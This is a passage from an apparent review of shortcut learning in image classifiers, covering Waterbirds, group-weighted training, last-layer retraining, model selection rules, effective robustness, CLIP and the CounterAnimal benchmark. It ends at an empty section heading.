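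The researchers then removed these frequencies from both the training and test pictures and trained new networks. Accuracy on ordinary held-out pictures rose by up to 10%, so the fine detail had been the better cue. On CIFAR-10, which shows everyday objects, the gain was only 0.6%. These findings seem to be the opposite of the texture bias in ImageNet networks, since these networks neglected fine texture when they needed it. In both cases, networks fail to use the intended signal when another cue is easier to learn.

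Unlike a cue such as grass behind cows, these low frequencies lowered the ordinary held-out score. A developer with only one network could not have seen this, because the drop became visible only when a second network, trained without the low frequencies, scored higher.

Removing low frequencies also raised accuracy on artificially foggy pictures by up to 40%. Part of this gain may have come from removing some of the fog itself, because fog mainly changes the low frequencies and the researchers removed them after adding the fog. Tests on photographs of objects in unfamiliar surroundings avoid this problem, and the two main examples showed gains of 8% and 4%.

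Şirin and colleagues reached similar conclusions with convolutional networks and vision transformers, and with different learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step. But Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, found that architecture and learning rate both matter. They added a small white square to every training picture, in a different place for each label, and compared accuracy on test pictures with and without the square. The gap in accuracy was smallest for convolutional networks and largest for vision transformers, and it grew at high learning rates.

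Şirin and colleagues asked whether the same kind of shortcut appears in every design, while Suhail and colleagues compared how strongly each design relied on one. The white square was a cue about position, which convolutional networks are less suited to use, so their advantage may not extend to colour, texture or compression. Suhail and colleagues' study is only a two-page student abstract, and its summary and main text differ on whether the transformers that did worst were given information about position.

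Larger networks may also keep a shortcut for longer, because they can memorise more complicated links between cue and label. Hidayat tested three networks with eight backgrounds per digit. The smallest, with 62,000 weights, correctly classified 71.3% of the digits with reassigned backgrounds, compared with 13.0% for a network of 175,000 weights and 26.6% for one of 369,000. The largest network did better than the middle one, so size alone does not determine the result. Hidayat excluded runs in which the two larger networks failed to learn the ordinary task, which may have affected the comparison.

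## Validation sets that break the shortcut, from 2019

Developers use results on the validation set to decide which network to keep, how strongly to restrict its weights and when to stop training. If a shortcut works in the validation pictures, as in the cow-and-camel example, these decisions favour classifiers that rely on it. They favour classifiers that recognise the animal's shape instead if half of the validation cows stand on sand. Since 2019 researchers have used validation sets that break the shortcut to choose settings and to retrain part of a network. This greatly reduces errors on unusual pictures in the standard tests, but someone usually has to know the shortcut and find enough pictures that break it.

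### Waterbirds

Much of this work uses a collection called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. In the 4,795 training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land:

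| Training pictures | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on each background. To calculate average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weight the four combinations of bird and background by their shares of the training pictures, so the result is close to what a random held-out set would give.

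A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet learned to classify every training picture correctly and averaged 97.3% on the test set, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training pictures, so a network could get all of them wrong and still average almost 99%.

### Group-weighted training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures, in which the 56 waterbirds on land count for very little. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimised the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

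minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ), where L_g(θ) = (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, ℓ is the loss on one picture, and the sum runs over the n_g training pictures in group g. They call the method group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO.

Each group has a weight q_g. After each batch, the procedure multiplies q_g by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and updates the network to lower the weighted loss. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence gradually. An earlier version that always picked the worst group was less stable.

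The new objective is not enough by itself, because a large network can memorise the rare pictures and still rely on the background for new ones. The loss is then close to zero in every group, including the worst. Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly, either with a much stronger penalty on large weights or by stopping after one pass through the pictures. The Waterbirds test scores were:

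| Settings | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group-weighted, average | Group-weighted, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Penalty 10,000 times stronger | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Under the usual settings, group weighting helped somewhat on Waterbirds but not at all on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits where the label was blond or dark hair and the shortcut was the person's sex. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% with or without group weighting. With the stronger penalty, group weighting raised it to 86.7%.

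The same restrictions made ordinary training much worse for the rare groups. A network that can't memorise every exception will misclassify some training pictures, and the average loss is lowest if the errors fall in small groups. With the strong penalty, ordinary training got only 35.7% of the worst group's training pictures right, compared with 97.5% for group-weighted training.

Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant they tuned on the validation set. At C = 2, the value they chose for Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the smaller group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

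### Last-layer retraining

Group-weighted training needs a group label for every training picture. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, needed them only for a small held-out set. Their method keeps most of an ordinary network and replaces its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score for each label:

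1. Train a network on the skewed training set in the ordinary way.
2. Run the held-out pictures through it and save the features that enter the last layer. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them.
3. Keep all the held-out pictures in the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others, so that background no longer predicts the label.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to these pictures by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero.
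5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the resulting weights.

The researchers chose the strength of the penalty by fitting the layer on half of the validation set and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half. On Waterbirds, fitting the layer on about 500 balanced pictures raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7%, because 500 pictures are few for fitting 2,048 weights.

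The last layer can only reweight features that the network already computes. The improvement therefore shows that the original network could represent the bird but had given the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues supported this with a second experiment, in which they tested networks on the same birds against plain grey. A network trained on the 95% link had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the ordinary test pictures and 93.7% on grey. A network trained with no exceptions to the link scored 38.4% on the ordinary pictures and 94% on grey. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%.

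However, much of the accuracy on Waterbirds comes from the earlier training on ImageNet. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights instead, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. When they fitted a last layer to the ImageNet network's features, without first training that network on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.7%. CelebA, which has 34 times as many training pictures, is better evidence that training on skewed data can itself produce the right features. There, retraining the last layer of a network that had started from random weights raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%.

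They also used Shah and colleagues' pictures of digits joined to cars and trucks, where the networks had relied only on the digit. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a network with a new last layer could recognise the vehicle almost as well as one trained on vehicles alone. When the digit always agreed, the features were about as useful as those of a network trained only on digits, which gave 61.4% accuracy. A few exceptions in training may therefore be enough for a network to learn the harder feature, even if it hardly uses it.

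It helps to train the new last layer on pictures the network has not seen. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% with held-out pictures but 80.7% with a balanced set of training pictures. The network had probably memorised the rare training pictures, so its features made them look easier to classify than new pictures of the same kind. In support of this, accuracy rose to 89.0% when the researchers left the rare group, blond men, out of the first stage of training and used them only for the last layer. The same change made no real difference on Waterbirds.

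Reweighting cannot correct every bias. Retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet network on the repainted pictures from the texture experiment raised its share of shape answers from 21% to 34%. The share was 81% when the whole network was trained on them.

### Choosing by average or by worst group

The selection rule can make a large difference to worst-group accuracy, as the six Waterbirds networks in the table of test scores show. A developer who chose by average accuracy would take the group-weighted network with the usual settings, whose worst-group accuracy is 76.9%. The ordinary network's average accuracy is only 0.1 points lower, well within sampling error, so a slightly different sample could have put it first, and its worst-group accuracy is 60.0%. A developer who chose by worst-group accuracy would take the group-weighted network that trained for one pass, which scores 86.0%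 on that measure.

Selecting by worst-group validation accuracy makes much less difference when every candidate comes from ordinary training, because validation can only choose among the classifiers that training produced. Sagawa and colleagues tuned ordinary networks by this measure and reached 63.7% on the test set, against 60.0% with the usual settings. Group-weighted training, tuned the same way, reached 91.4%. Kirichenko and colleagues tried eight settings for ordinary training, and the network with the best worst-group accuracy, 76.5%, was within 0.1 points of the best average accuracy.

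### Methods under equal selection rules

A related line of research, called domain generalisation, trains on several collections, or domains, and tests on another. By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of methods for it, often without disclosing how they had chosen the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, point out that some may have used the test pictures. They compared ordinary training with eight special methods on seven groups of collections, including Beery and colleagues' wildlife photographs, and applied three selection rules to all of them:

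- Training domains: set aside a fifth of the pictures from each training domain and choose the settings with the highest accuracy on these.
- Leave one domain out: choose the settings with the highest average accuracy in cross-validation that uses each training domain as one fold.
- Test domain: choose on a validation set from the test domain itself. This is a form of cheating, so they limited each method to 20 looks and called the rule an oracle.

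They drew 20 random settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, which took 45,900 networks. Average accuracies were:

| Selection rule | Ordinary training | Best special method |
|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% |

No special method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any rule. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on the four groups of collections that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared with earlier work. They attribute this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and note that these might help other methods too. Their result suggests that unequal conditions explained much of the special methods' reported advantage, though it does not show that those methods never work.

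The result on Colored MNIST, a set of coloured digits in which the link between colour and label changes between domains, depended on how models were selected. Arjovsky and colleagues had designed the dataset to test invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for features on which the same last layer works best in every domain. With validation pictures from the training domains, the method scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. With validation pictures from the test domain, the method scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. A likely explanation is that colour still helps predict the label in validation pictures from the training domains.

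Selecting models by leaving one domain out seems closest to the real task, but it did worse than selecting them on the training domains. Most of the difference comes from Colored MNIST, where accuracy with ordinary training fell from 52.0% to 34.2%. On the other six datasets, ordinary training averaged 68.7% with leave-one-domain-out selection and 69.5% with selection on the training domains.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. By their standard, the Waterbirds results rely on something close to oracle selection, because the validation set has the same balance of backgrounds as the test set. Sagawa and colleagues say they balanced the validation set this way to compare methods fairly, and that splitting it off from the training data would make tuning harder and noisier.

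Developers who have balanced pictures can also train on them directly. Kirichenko and colleagues trained all layers of the ImageNet network on the balanced Waterbirds validation pictures alone. Its worst-group accuracy was 89.3%, less than four percentage points below the result of last-layer retraining, although they used none of the 4,795 training pictures.

### Too few exceptions

If Sagawa and colleagues had split off the validation set at random, it would have contained about 14 waterbirds on land. An accuracy of 90% on 14 pictures has a margin of error of about 16 points, too wide to distinguish most of the methods they compared.

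In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested several methods under harsher conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They used five data sets, including portraits with an added watermark and microscope slides from two hospitals. For four of these, they kept only 800 training and 200 validation pictures and made the shortcut agree with the label in up to 98% of them. At 98%, each rare group, in which the shortcut and label disagreed, had eight pictures for training and two for validation.

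When a group has only two validation pictures, its measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and random guessing will get both right a quarter of the time. A balanced set for last-layer retraining would contain eight pictures if drawn from the validation set, or 32 if drawn from the training set, compared with about 500 for Waterbirds. Delzer and Bender found that the shortage of exceptions made model selection and tuning unreliable.

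The need for group labels was another obstacle. As an alternative to hand labelling, the pictures were grouped with SpRAy, which sorts heat maps by similarity, but this method had trouble with complex cues and very small groups.

Methods based on explanations of the network's answers generally did better than group-weighted training and last-layer retraining. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation:

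1. A generative model edits each picture slightly until the network changes its answer.
2. A teacher decides whether the edited picture really shows the other class.
3. If it does not, the edit has changed only a shortcut. The picture goes into the training set with its original label, as a new exception.
4. The network trains again on the enlarged set.

This can work even when the original data contain no exceptions. But the teacher supplies knowledge that was not available to the other methods. The teacher is meant to be a human expert, though experiments can use a classifier trained without the shortcut instead. Bender also helped to develop the method, so the comparison is not fully independent.

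### Correcting one shortcut at a time

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, whereas real pictures often contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two planted shortcuts. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each picture has a city or country background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of the training pictures, independently of each other, so both mismatch in only 0.25%.

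They then gave each correction method labels for one shortcut or for both. Subtracting the drops they report from each network's average accuracy gives these figures:

| Method | Shortcuts labelled | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None in training | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group-weighted | Background | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group-weighted | Object | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
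| Group-weighted | Both | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | Both | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |

Correcting for either the background or the object alone made the networks depend more on the other. The effect was much larger for group-weighted training than for last-layer retraining, which also corrected less. A validation set that breaks only the background link would have shown an improvement from 82.3% to 91.8%, but not the 17-point loss on pictures with unusual objects. Reliance on one shortcut does not always fall as reliance on another rises. Stojnić and colleagues' networks picked up more traces of resizing and camera make when they relied more on compression.

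Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the validation pictures of cartons do. A standard ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76.1% of all validation pictures. Adding a similar watermark to every validation picture raised the model's accuracy on cartons by 40 points but lowered its overall accuracy to 49.4%. The validation set had broken the link between watermark and carton by accident, but a low score in one of 1,000 categories was not enough to identify the cause.

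Their own remedy trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit, such as swapped backgrounds or swapped objects, and another layer that sets how much weight each one gets. On UrbanCars it correctly classified 90.8% of the pictures where both cues were unusual. The method needs no labels for individual pictures, but the developers must know every shortcut and be able to edit it.

### Imperfect validators

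A program can make such edits, and a second program, called a validator, can check that each edit has left the object intact. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (November 2026), Alavi analysed what happens when the edits cover only some shortcuts and the validator makes mistakes.

In Alavi's simplified linear model, a cue that agrees with the label in a share u of the training pictures carries the weight

s = ln( u / (1 − u) )

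The classifier adds the weights of the cues that point to the correct label, subtracts the weights of those that point to the wrong one, and is right if the total is positive. Suppose the shape of a car is right 90% of the time, which gives it a weight of 2.2, and the background and the second object are each right 95% of the time, which gives each a weight of 2.9. For a picture with a usual background and an unusual second object, the background cancels out the misleading object and the total is 2.2 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2.2, so the classifier is right. If edits remove the link between background and label, the background no longer counts, so the total becomes 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 and the classifier is wrong.

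Alavi proved that covering more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model, even when it lowers accuracy on some groups. The UrbanCars results are consistent with this, since every correction in the table raised accuracy on pictures where both cues were unusual. Developers don't need to cover every shortcut, as long as the intended signal outweighs the uncovered ones combined.

The validator's mistakes matter most when it accepts an edit that has changed the object while the picture keeps its old label. If p is the share of pictures in which the intended signal is right, and R is the total weight of the shortcuts that the edits do not cover, the classifier stays right on every group as long as the share of such mistakes is below

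( p − 1/(1 + e^(−R)) ) / ( 2p − 1 )

With p = 99% and one uncovered shortcut that is right 95% of the time, the limit is about 4%. If the edits cover every shortcut, the limit is 50%.

If the training data contain no exceptions to an uncovered shortcut, a classifier that fits every picture has no tolerance for wrongly accepted edits. In a simulation, one such edit among 1,000 pictures reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. The classifier could fit that picture using the uncovered shortcut but not the intended signal. Penalising large weights restored some tolerance, and in theory one genuine exception to the shortcut also keeps the classifier from ignoring the intended signal.

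Alavi used the theory to build a method that proposes edits based on the network's mistakes. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, it outperformed methods that use group labels when it had a ready-made library of exact edits. With edits from a generative model, it did better than ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but worse than with the exact edits. The library already contained the right edit for each benchmark, so the results with the generative model are a better guide to what developers could expect with an unfamiliar shortcut.

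### Working without group labels

Other methods try to find the exceptions themselves. Many of them still use group labels in the validation set to choose their settings, as Kirichenko and colleagues point out. In November 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, presented CHORD, which compares how several networks represent the same pictures:

1. Run the training pictures through the network that needs correcting and through other networks with different training.
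2. In each network's features, find the centre of every class. Mark a picture as an outlier if it lies closer to the centre of another class than to its own.
3. Return to the first network and shrink the features that separate the outliers from the rest of their class.
4. Keep the pictures that were outliers in the first network and now lie closest to their own class. These are the likely exceptions, such as waterbirds on land.
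5. Retrain the last layer on equal numbers of likely exceptions and ordinary pictures.

The other networks can help because a background that is hard to separate from the bird in one set of features may stand out in another. The researchers tested CHORD on seven image, text and speech benchmarks. On the four standard ones, it had higher worst-group accuracy than every other method they compared that uses no information about the shortcut.

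No such method can work on every data set. Alavi cites a proof that two different worlds can produce identical training data but differ in which cue will remain reliable. CHORD must assume that the exceptions are rare and resemble another class, which fits Waterbirds well. It could not work in the tank story, where there were no exceptions. Its developers could measure its success only because the benchmarks came with group labels.

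## Whether broader training data removes the problem, from 2020

Developers can train a classifier on pictures so varied that few cues reliably go with a label, instead of repairing one that has learned from a skewed collection. This has done more than special training methods to maintain accuracy on unfamiliar photographs. It weakens cues peculiar to one collection, but a model can still learn cues that are common across much of the web. Such broad training data also makes it hard to be sure that test pictures were not in it.

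### Ordinary accuracy as a predictor

When Recht and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on a new set of pictures, ImageNetV2, the old and new scores lay close to a straight line. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, extended the comparison to 204 ImageNet classifiers and more test sets, including ObjectNet, which shows objects against random backgrounds and from unusual angles. A classifier's accuracy on held-out pictures from its training source again predicted its accuracy on other test sets. Among standard classifiers, a line accounted for practically all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet.

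Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similar lines in experiments with more than 3,000 models. Changing a network's size, training time or number of training pictures moved it along the line but seldom off it. The fit was almost as close for satellite pictures from later years, at 98%. It was looser for wildlife cameras in new places, where backgrounds matter most, at 88% for networks pretrained on ImageNet and 54% for those that were not.

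The lines are straightest after a change of scale, which replaces each accuracy by Φ⁻¹(accuracy), the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The skill-and-difficulty model of Recht and colleagues gives a reason. On this scale a classifier of skill s scores z = (s − μ)/c, where μ is the average difficulty of the pictures and c grows with the spread in difficulty. For a second test set with values μ′ and c′, eliminating s gives

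z′ = (c/c′) · z + (μ − μ′)/c′

which is a straight line. It appears because a single number, the skill, determines both scores. A classifier that improved on cows in pastures while getting worse on cows on beaches would need two numbers and could leave the line.

This regularity is somewhat reassuring for developers, because the classifier with the best ordinary validation score would also tend to perform best elsewhere. But every standard classifier that Taori and colleagues tested still lost accuracy on ImageNetV2.

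### Effective robustness

A more accurate classifier usually does better on unfamiliar pictures too, so a higher score there does not prove that it copes better with the change. Taori and colleagues therefore measure how far a classifier f lies above the line for standard ones:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β( acc₁(f) )

Here acc₁ is ordinary accuracy, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted pictures, β gives the accuracy that the line predicts, and ρ is the effective robustness. For example, a standard classifier with 75% accuracy on ImageNet scores about 63% on ImageNetV2. A classifier that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 therefore has an effective robustness of about 69 − 63 = 6 points.

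By this measure, most of the special training methods that Taori and colleagues examined gave little or no protection against natural changes, even when they protected against artificial noise or blur. Training on more varied data was the only method that helped on several test sets, and its effect was small and uneven. One large network trained with 300 million extra pictures gained 1.1 points on ImageNetV2, while another trained on the same pictures fell slightly below the line.

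A classifier can also gain effective robustness by getting worse. If the standard classifier above replaced 53% of its answers with random labels, its accuracy would fall from 75% to about 35% on the ordinary test and from 63% to about 29.5% on the new pictures. The Fisher vector classifier that Recht and colleagues tested had almost the same ordinary accuracy but scored only 24.1% on the new pictures, so the randomized classifier appears about five points more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore also require relative robustness, meaning that the intervention must raise the model's acc₂. Networks trained to resist tiny malicious changes to pictures failed this requirement on one set of video frames. They lay 6.7 points above the line on average but were 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks.

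### CLIP

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), by Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced CLIP, a model that rose far above the line without losing accuracy. CLIP learned from 400 million web pictures and their captions. It has one network for pictures and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists for a picture and its own caption more similar, and those for mismatched pairs less similar. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel" and chooses the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has not been trained on the task's labelled pictures.

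Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven shifted collections, which included sketches, artworks, video frames and ObjectNet. The gap between its accuracy on ImageNet and on these collections was up to 75% smaller than for ImageNet classifiers. They say this is to be expected because a model that has not trained on ImageNet cannot have learned cues that work only there. They add that it can still use any cue its own training pictures share with the test pictures.

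Radford and colleagues then fitted a new last layer to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labelled training pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven shifted collections fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, whose makers had copied ImageNet's procedure, and fell by 4.7 points on artworks and 3.8 on ObjectNet. An ordinary held-out test would have shown only the 9.2-point improvement. The new layer may have learned shortcuts specific to ImageNet, though Radford and colleagues say they don't know whether this explains the result.

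### Training pictures or captions

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their variety, the captions, the phrases used at test time, and the loss function.

To isolate the effect of the captions, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures from Flickr. They trained one network on the pictures and this text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same pictures with ordinary labels. Both networks followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

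In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the varied pictures but removed most of the language. They started with about 15 million Flickr pictures and a network that had learned, without text, to produce similar features for altered copies of the same picture. They then trained the network as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose text named exactly one ImageNet label. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted collections, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions. Its effective robustness was therefore similar, although its training used no language model.

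The other possible causes did not explain the gain in robustness. Changing the test phrases had no more effect than mixing in random answers, and similar loss functions gave little robustness when the training pictures came from ImageNet. Earlier experiments had ruled out the number of pictures alone, because using random subsets changed accuracy but not effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training pictures are responsible, and that captions help mainly by making it easy to collect varied pictures.

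The comparison of captions with labels is convincing, since the pictures were identical. But these networks were far less accurate than OpenAI's best CLIP, and the experiments do not identify which kind of variety matters, because ImageNet and the Flickr collection differ in many ways.

### When higher accuracy predicts worse results

A shortcut can reverse the line. As before, let a be accuracy on pictures where the cue agrees with the label and b accuracy on the rest. Suppose a change in training raises a by one point but lowers b by five. The effect on overall accuracy depends on the share of pictures where the cue agrees:

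| Share where the cue agrees | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% (ordinary test set) | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = +0.70 points |
| 94% (mild shift) | 0.94 × 1 − 0.06 × 5 = +0.64 points |
| 50% (link removed) | 0.50 × 1 − 0.50 × 5 = −2.00 points |

The change improves scores on both the ordinary test and a test with a mild shift, and its harm shows only on a test without the link. A change that raises both a and b improves scores on all three tests, so a rising line can mean either that models are improving in general or that the shift leaves their shortcuts intact.

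Miller and colleagues had already found an exception to the line in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides for detecting breast cancer. Among networks with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Researchers could not tell from the ordinary score which networks depended on the training hospitals' staining and scanning.

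Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, used the same collection to test 1,000 classifiers. They made these by refitting the last layer of ten trained networks with different random starts and numbers of training passes. For nearly every network, accuracy at the new hospital tended to fall as ordinary accuracy rose. The differences in ordinary accuracy were small, so they trained 24,000 more classifiers with a penalty that pushed the classifiers to use different features. With these, accuracy at the new hospital clearly rose with ordinary accuracy up to a point and then fell.

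They also showed how earlier studies could have missed this. When they kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks on one chart, the downward slopes disappeared, because differences between the networks hid the trend within each. They found reversals to varying degrees in four of five further data sets, including Waterbirds.

Developers would not normally build the penalised classifiers, but the ordinary runs are close to everyday practice, since developers often use validation scores to decide when to stop training. A rule that works for choosing between AlexNet and a modern network may fail for choosing between two versions of the same network. According to *Accuracy on the wrong line*, noisy data and irrelevant features can together reverse the relation, even without a shortcut.

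### Tests that leave the shortcut in place

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular robustness tests cannot measure what researchers use them for, because the cues that models rely on still work in the new places or styles these tests contain. Removing a shortcut therefore doesn't improve test results, which would help explain why ordinary training so often matches special methods, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found. They derive conditions under which a shift does reveal reliance on unstable cues, and prove that under these conditions there should not be a strong positive correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data. Most of the leading collections they examined still show this correlation.

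They recommend looking for events that break a real-world correlation, such as a pandemic. Their argument is a reason not to treat a rising line as evidence that shortcuts are rare. It does not show that the models on the line use shortcuts, because a test that leaves every cue intact cannot show whether a model relies on them.

Average accuracy on a shifted test set can also hide subsets of pictures on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed OODSelect to search for these subsets. They found such subsets in widely used collections, and some covered more than half of the test set.

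A search through thousands of pictures will find some that fit any pattern by luck, but the subsets had recognisable themes, which makes luck a less likely explanation. According to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers also separated out the pictures that models most often got wrong, to avoid mistaking difficult pictures for evidence of shortcuts.

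### Backgrounds that mislead CLIP

Most of the tests on which CLIP did well had been designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built one around CLIP's own weaknesses, called CounterAnimal:

1. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs for each of many animals from iNaturalist, a site where people share observations of wildlife.
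2. They removed unclear pictures by hand and labelled the backgrounds, such as snow, grass or water.
3. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds.
4. For each animal, they put the background with the highest accuracy in an easy group and the one with the lowest in a hard group.

The result has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP model used in step 3 recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. Accuracy over all the animals was:

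| Model and training pictures | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (used to choose) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's collection | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
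| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

LAION-2B has about five times as many images as LAION-400M, but training on it reduced the drop by only 1.6 points. DataComp-1B, which is smaller than LAION-2B but more strictly filtered, reduced the drop much more. Adding more images of the same kind helped little, which fits the earlier finding that variety and quality matter more than quantity. Larger CLIP networks also tended to have smaller drops.

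Wang and colleagues also conclude that ImageNet classifiers are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP is. The table supports this only weakly. OpenAI's CLIP and the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 were equally accurate on the easy group, and CLIP scored about five points lower on the hard group. The gap between the DataComp model and ConvNeXt-L was under two points. The test was also bound to be harder on CLIP, because the researchers chose the backgrounds based on CLIP's mistakes.

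Selecting test data by one model's mistakes also exaggerates that model's drop in accuracy. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 70% on each of five backgrounds and is tested on 150 photographs of each. Chance alone would put its best and worst scores about nine points apart on average, well over the five-point threshold. Chance cannot explain most of a 30-point drop, but it may partly explain why the other models' drops were smaller. ImageNet-A, which consists of pictures that one ResNet-50 had misclassified, shows a related effect. Taori and colleagues found that among networks better than that ResNet-50, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A.

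Later researchers questioned whether the background causes the whole drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) separated the object from its surroundings before classification. The gap between easy and hard photographs stayed at around 10 and 6 points for two strong CLIP models. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) masked groups of related pixels to see which ones affected CLIP's answers, and traced much of the error to viewpoint, the size of the animal and confusion between similar species. For example, polar bears photographed on grass may also be farther away. CounterAnimal compares different photographs, so it cannot separate these causes as cleanly as a test that pastes one animal onto several backgrounds.

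A controlled experiment by Wang and colleagues is better evidence that CLIP's training method allows shortcuts. They made pictures of nine kinds of object in which the background colour went with the label 80% of the time, and tested models on pictures with other combinations. Further training with CLIP's loss gave no meaningful protection compared with ordinary training. Captions that named both the object and the background colour did not help either. Fang and colleagues likewise concluded that neither captions nor the loss function makes a model robust.

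### Held-out pictures for a model trained on the web

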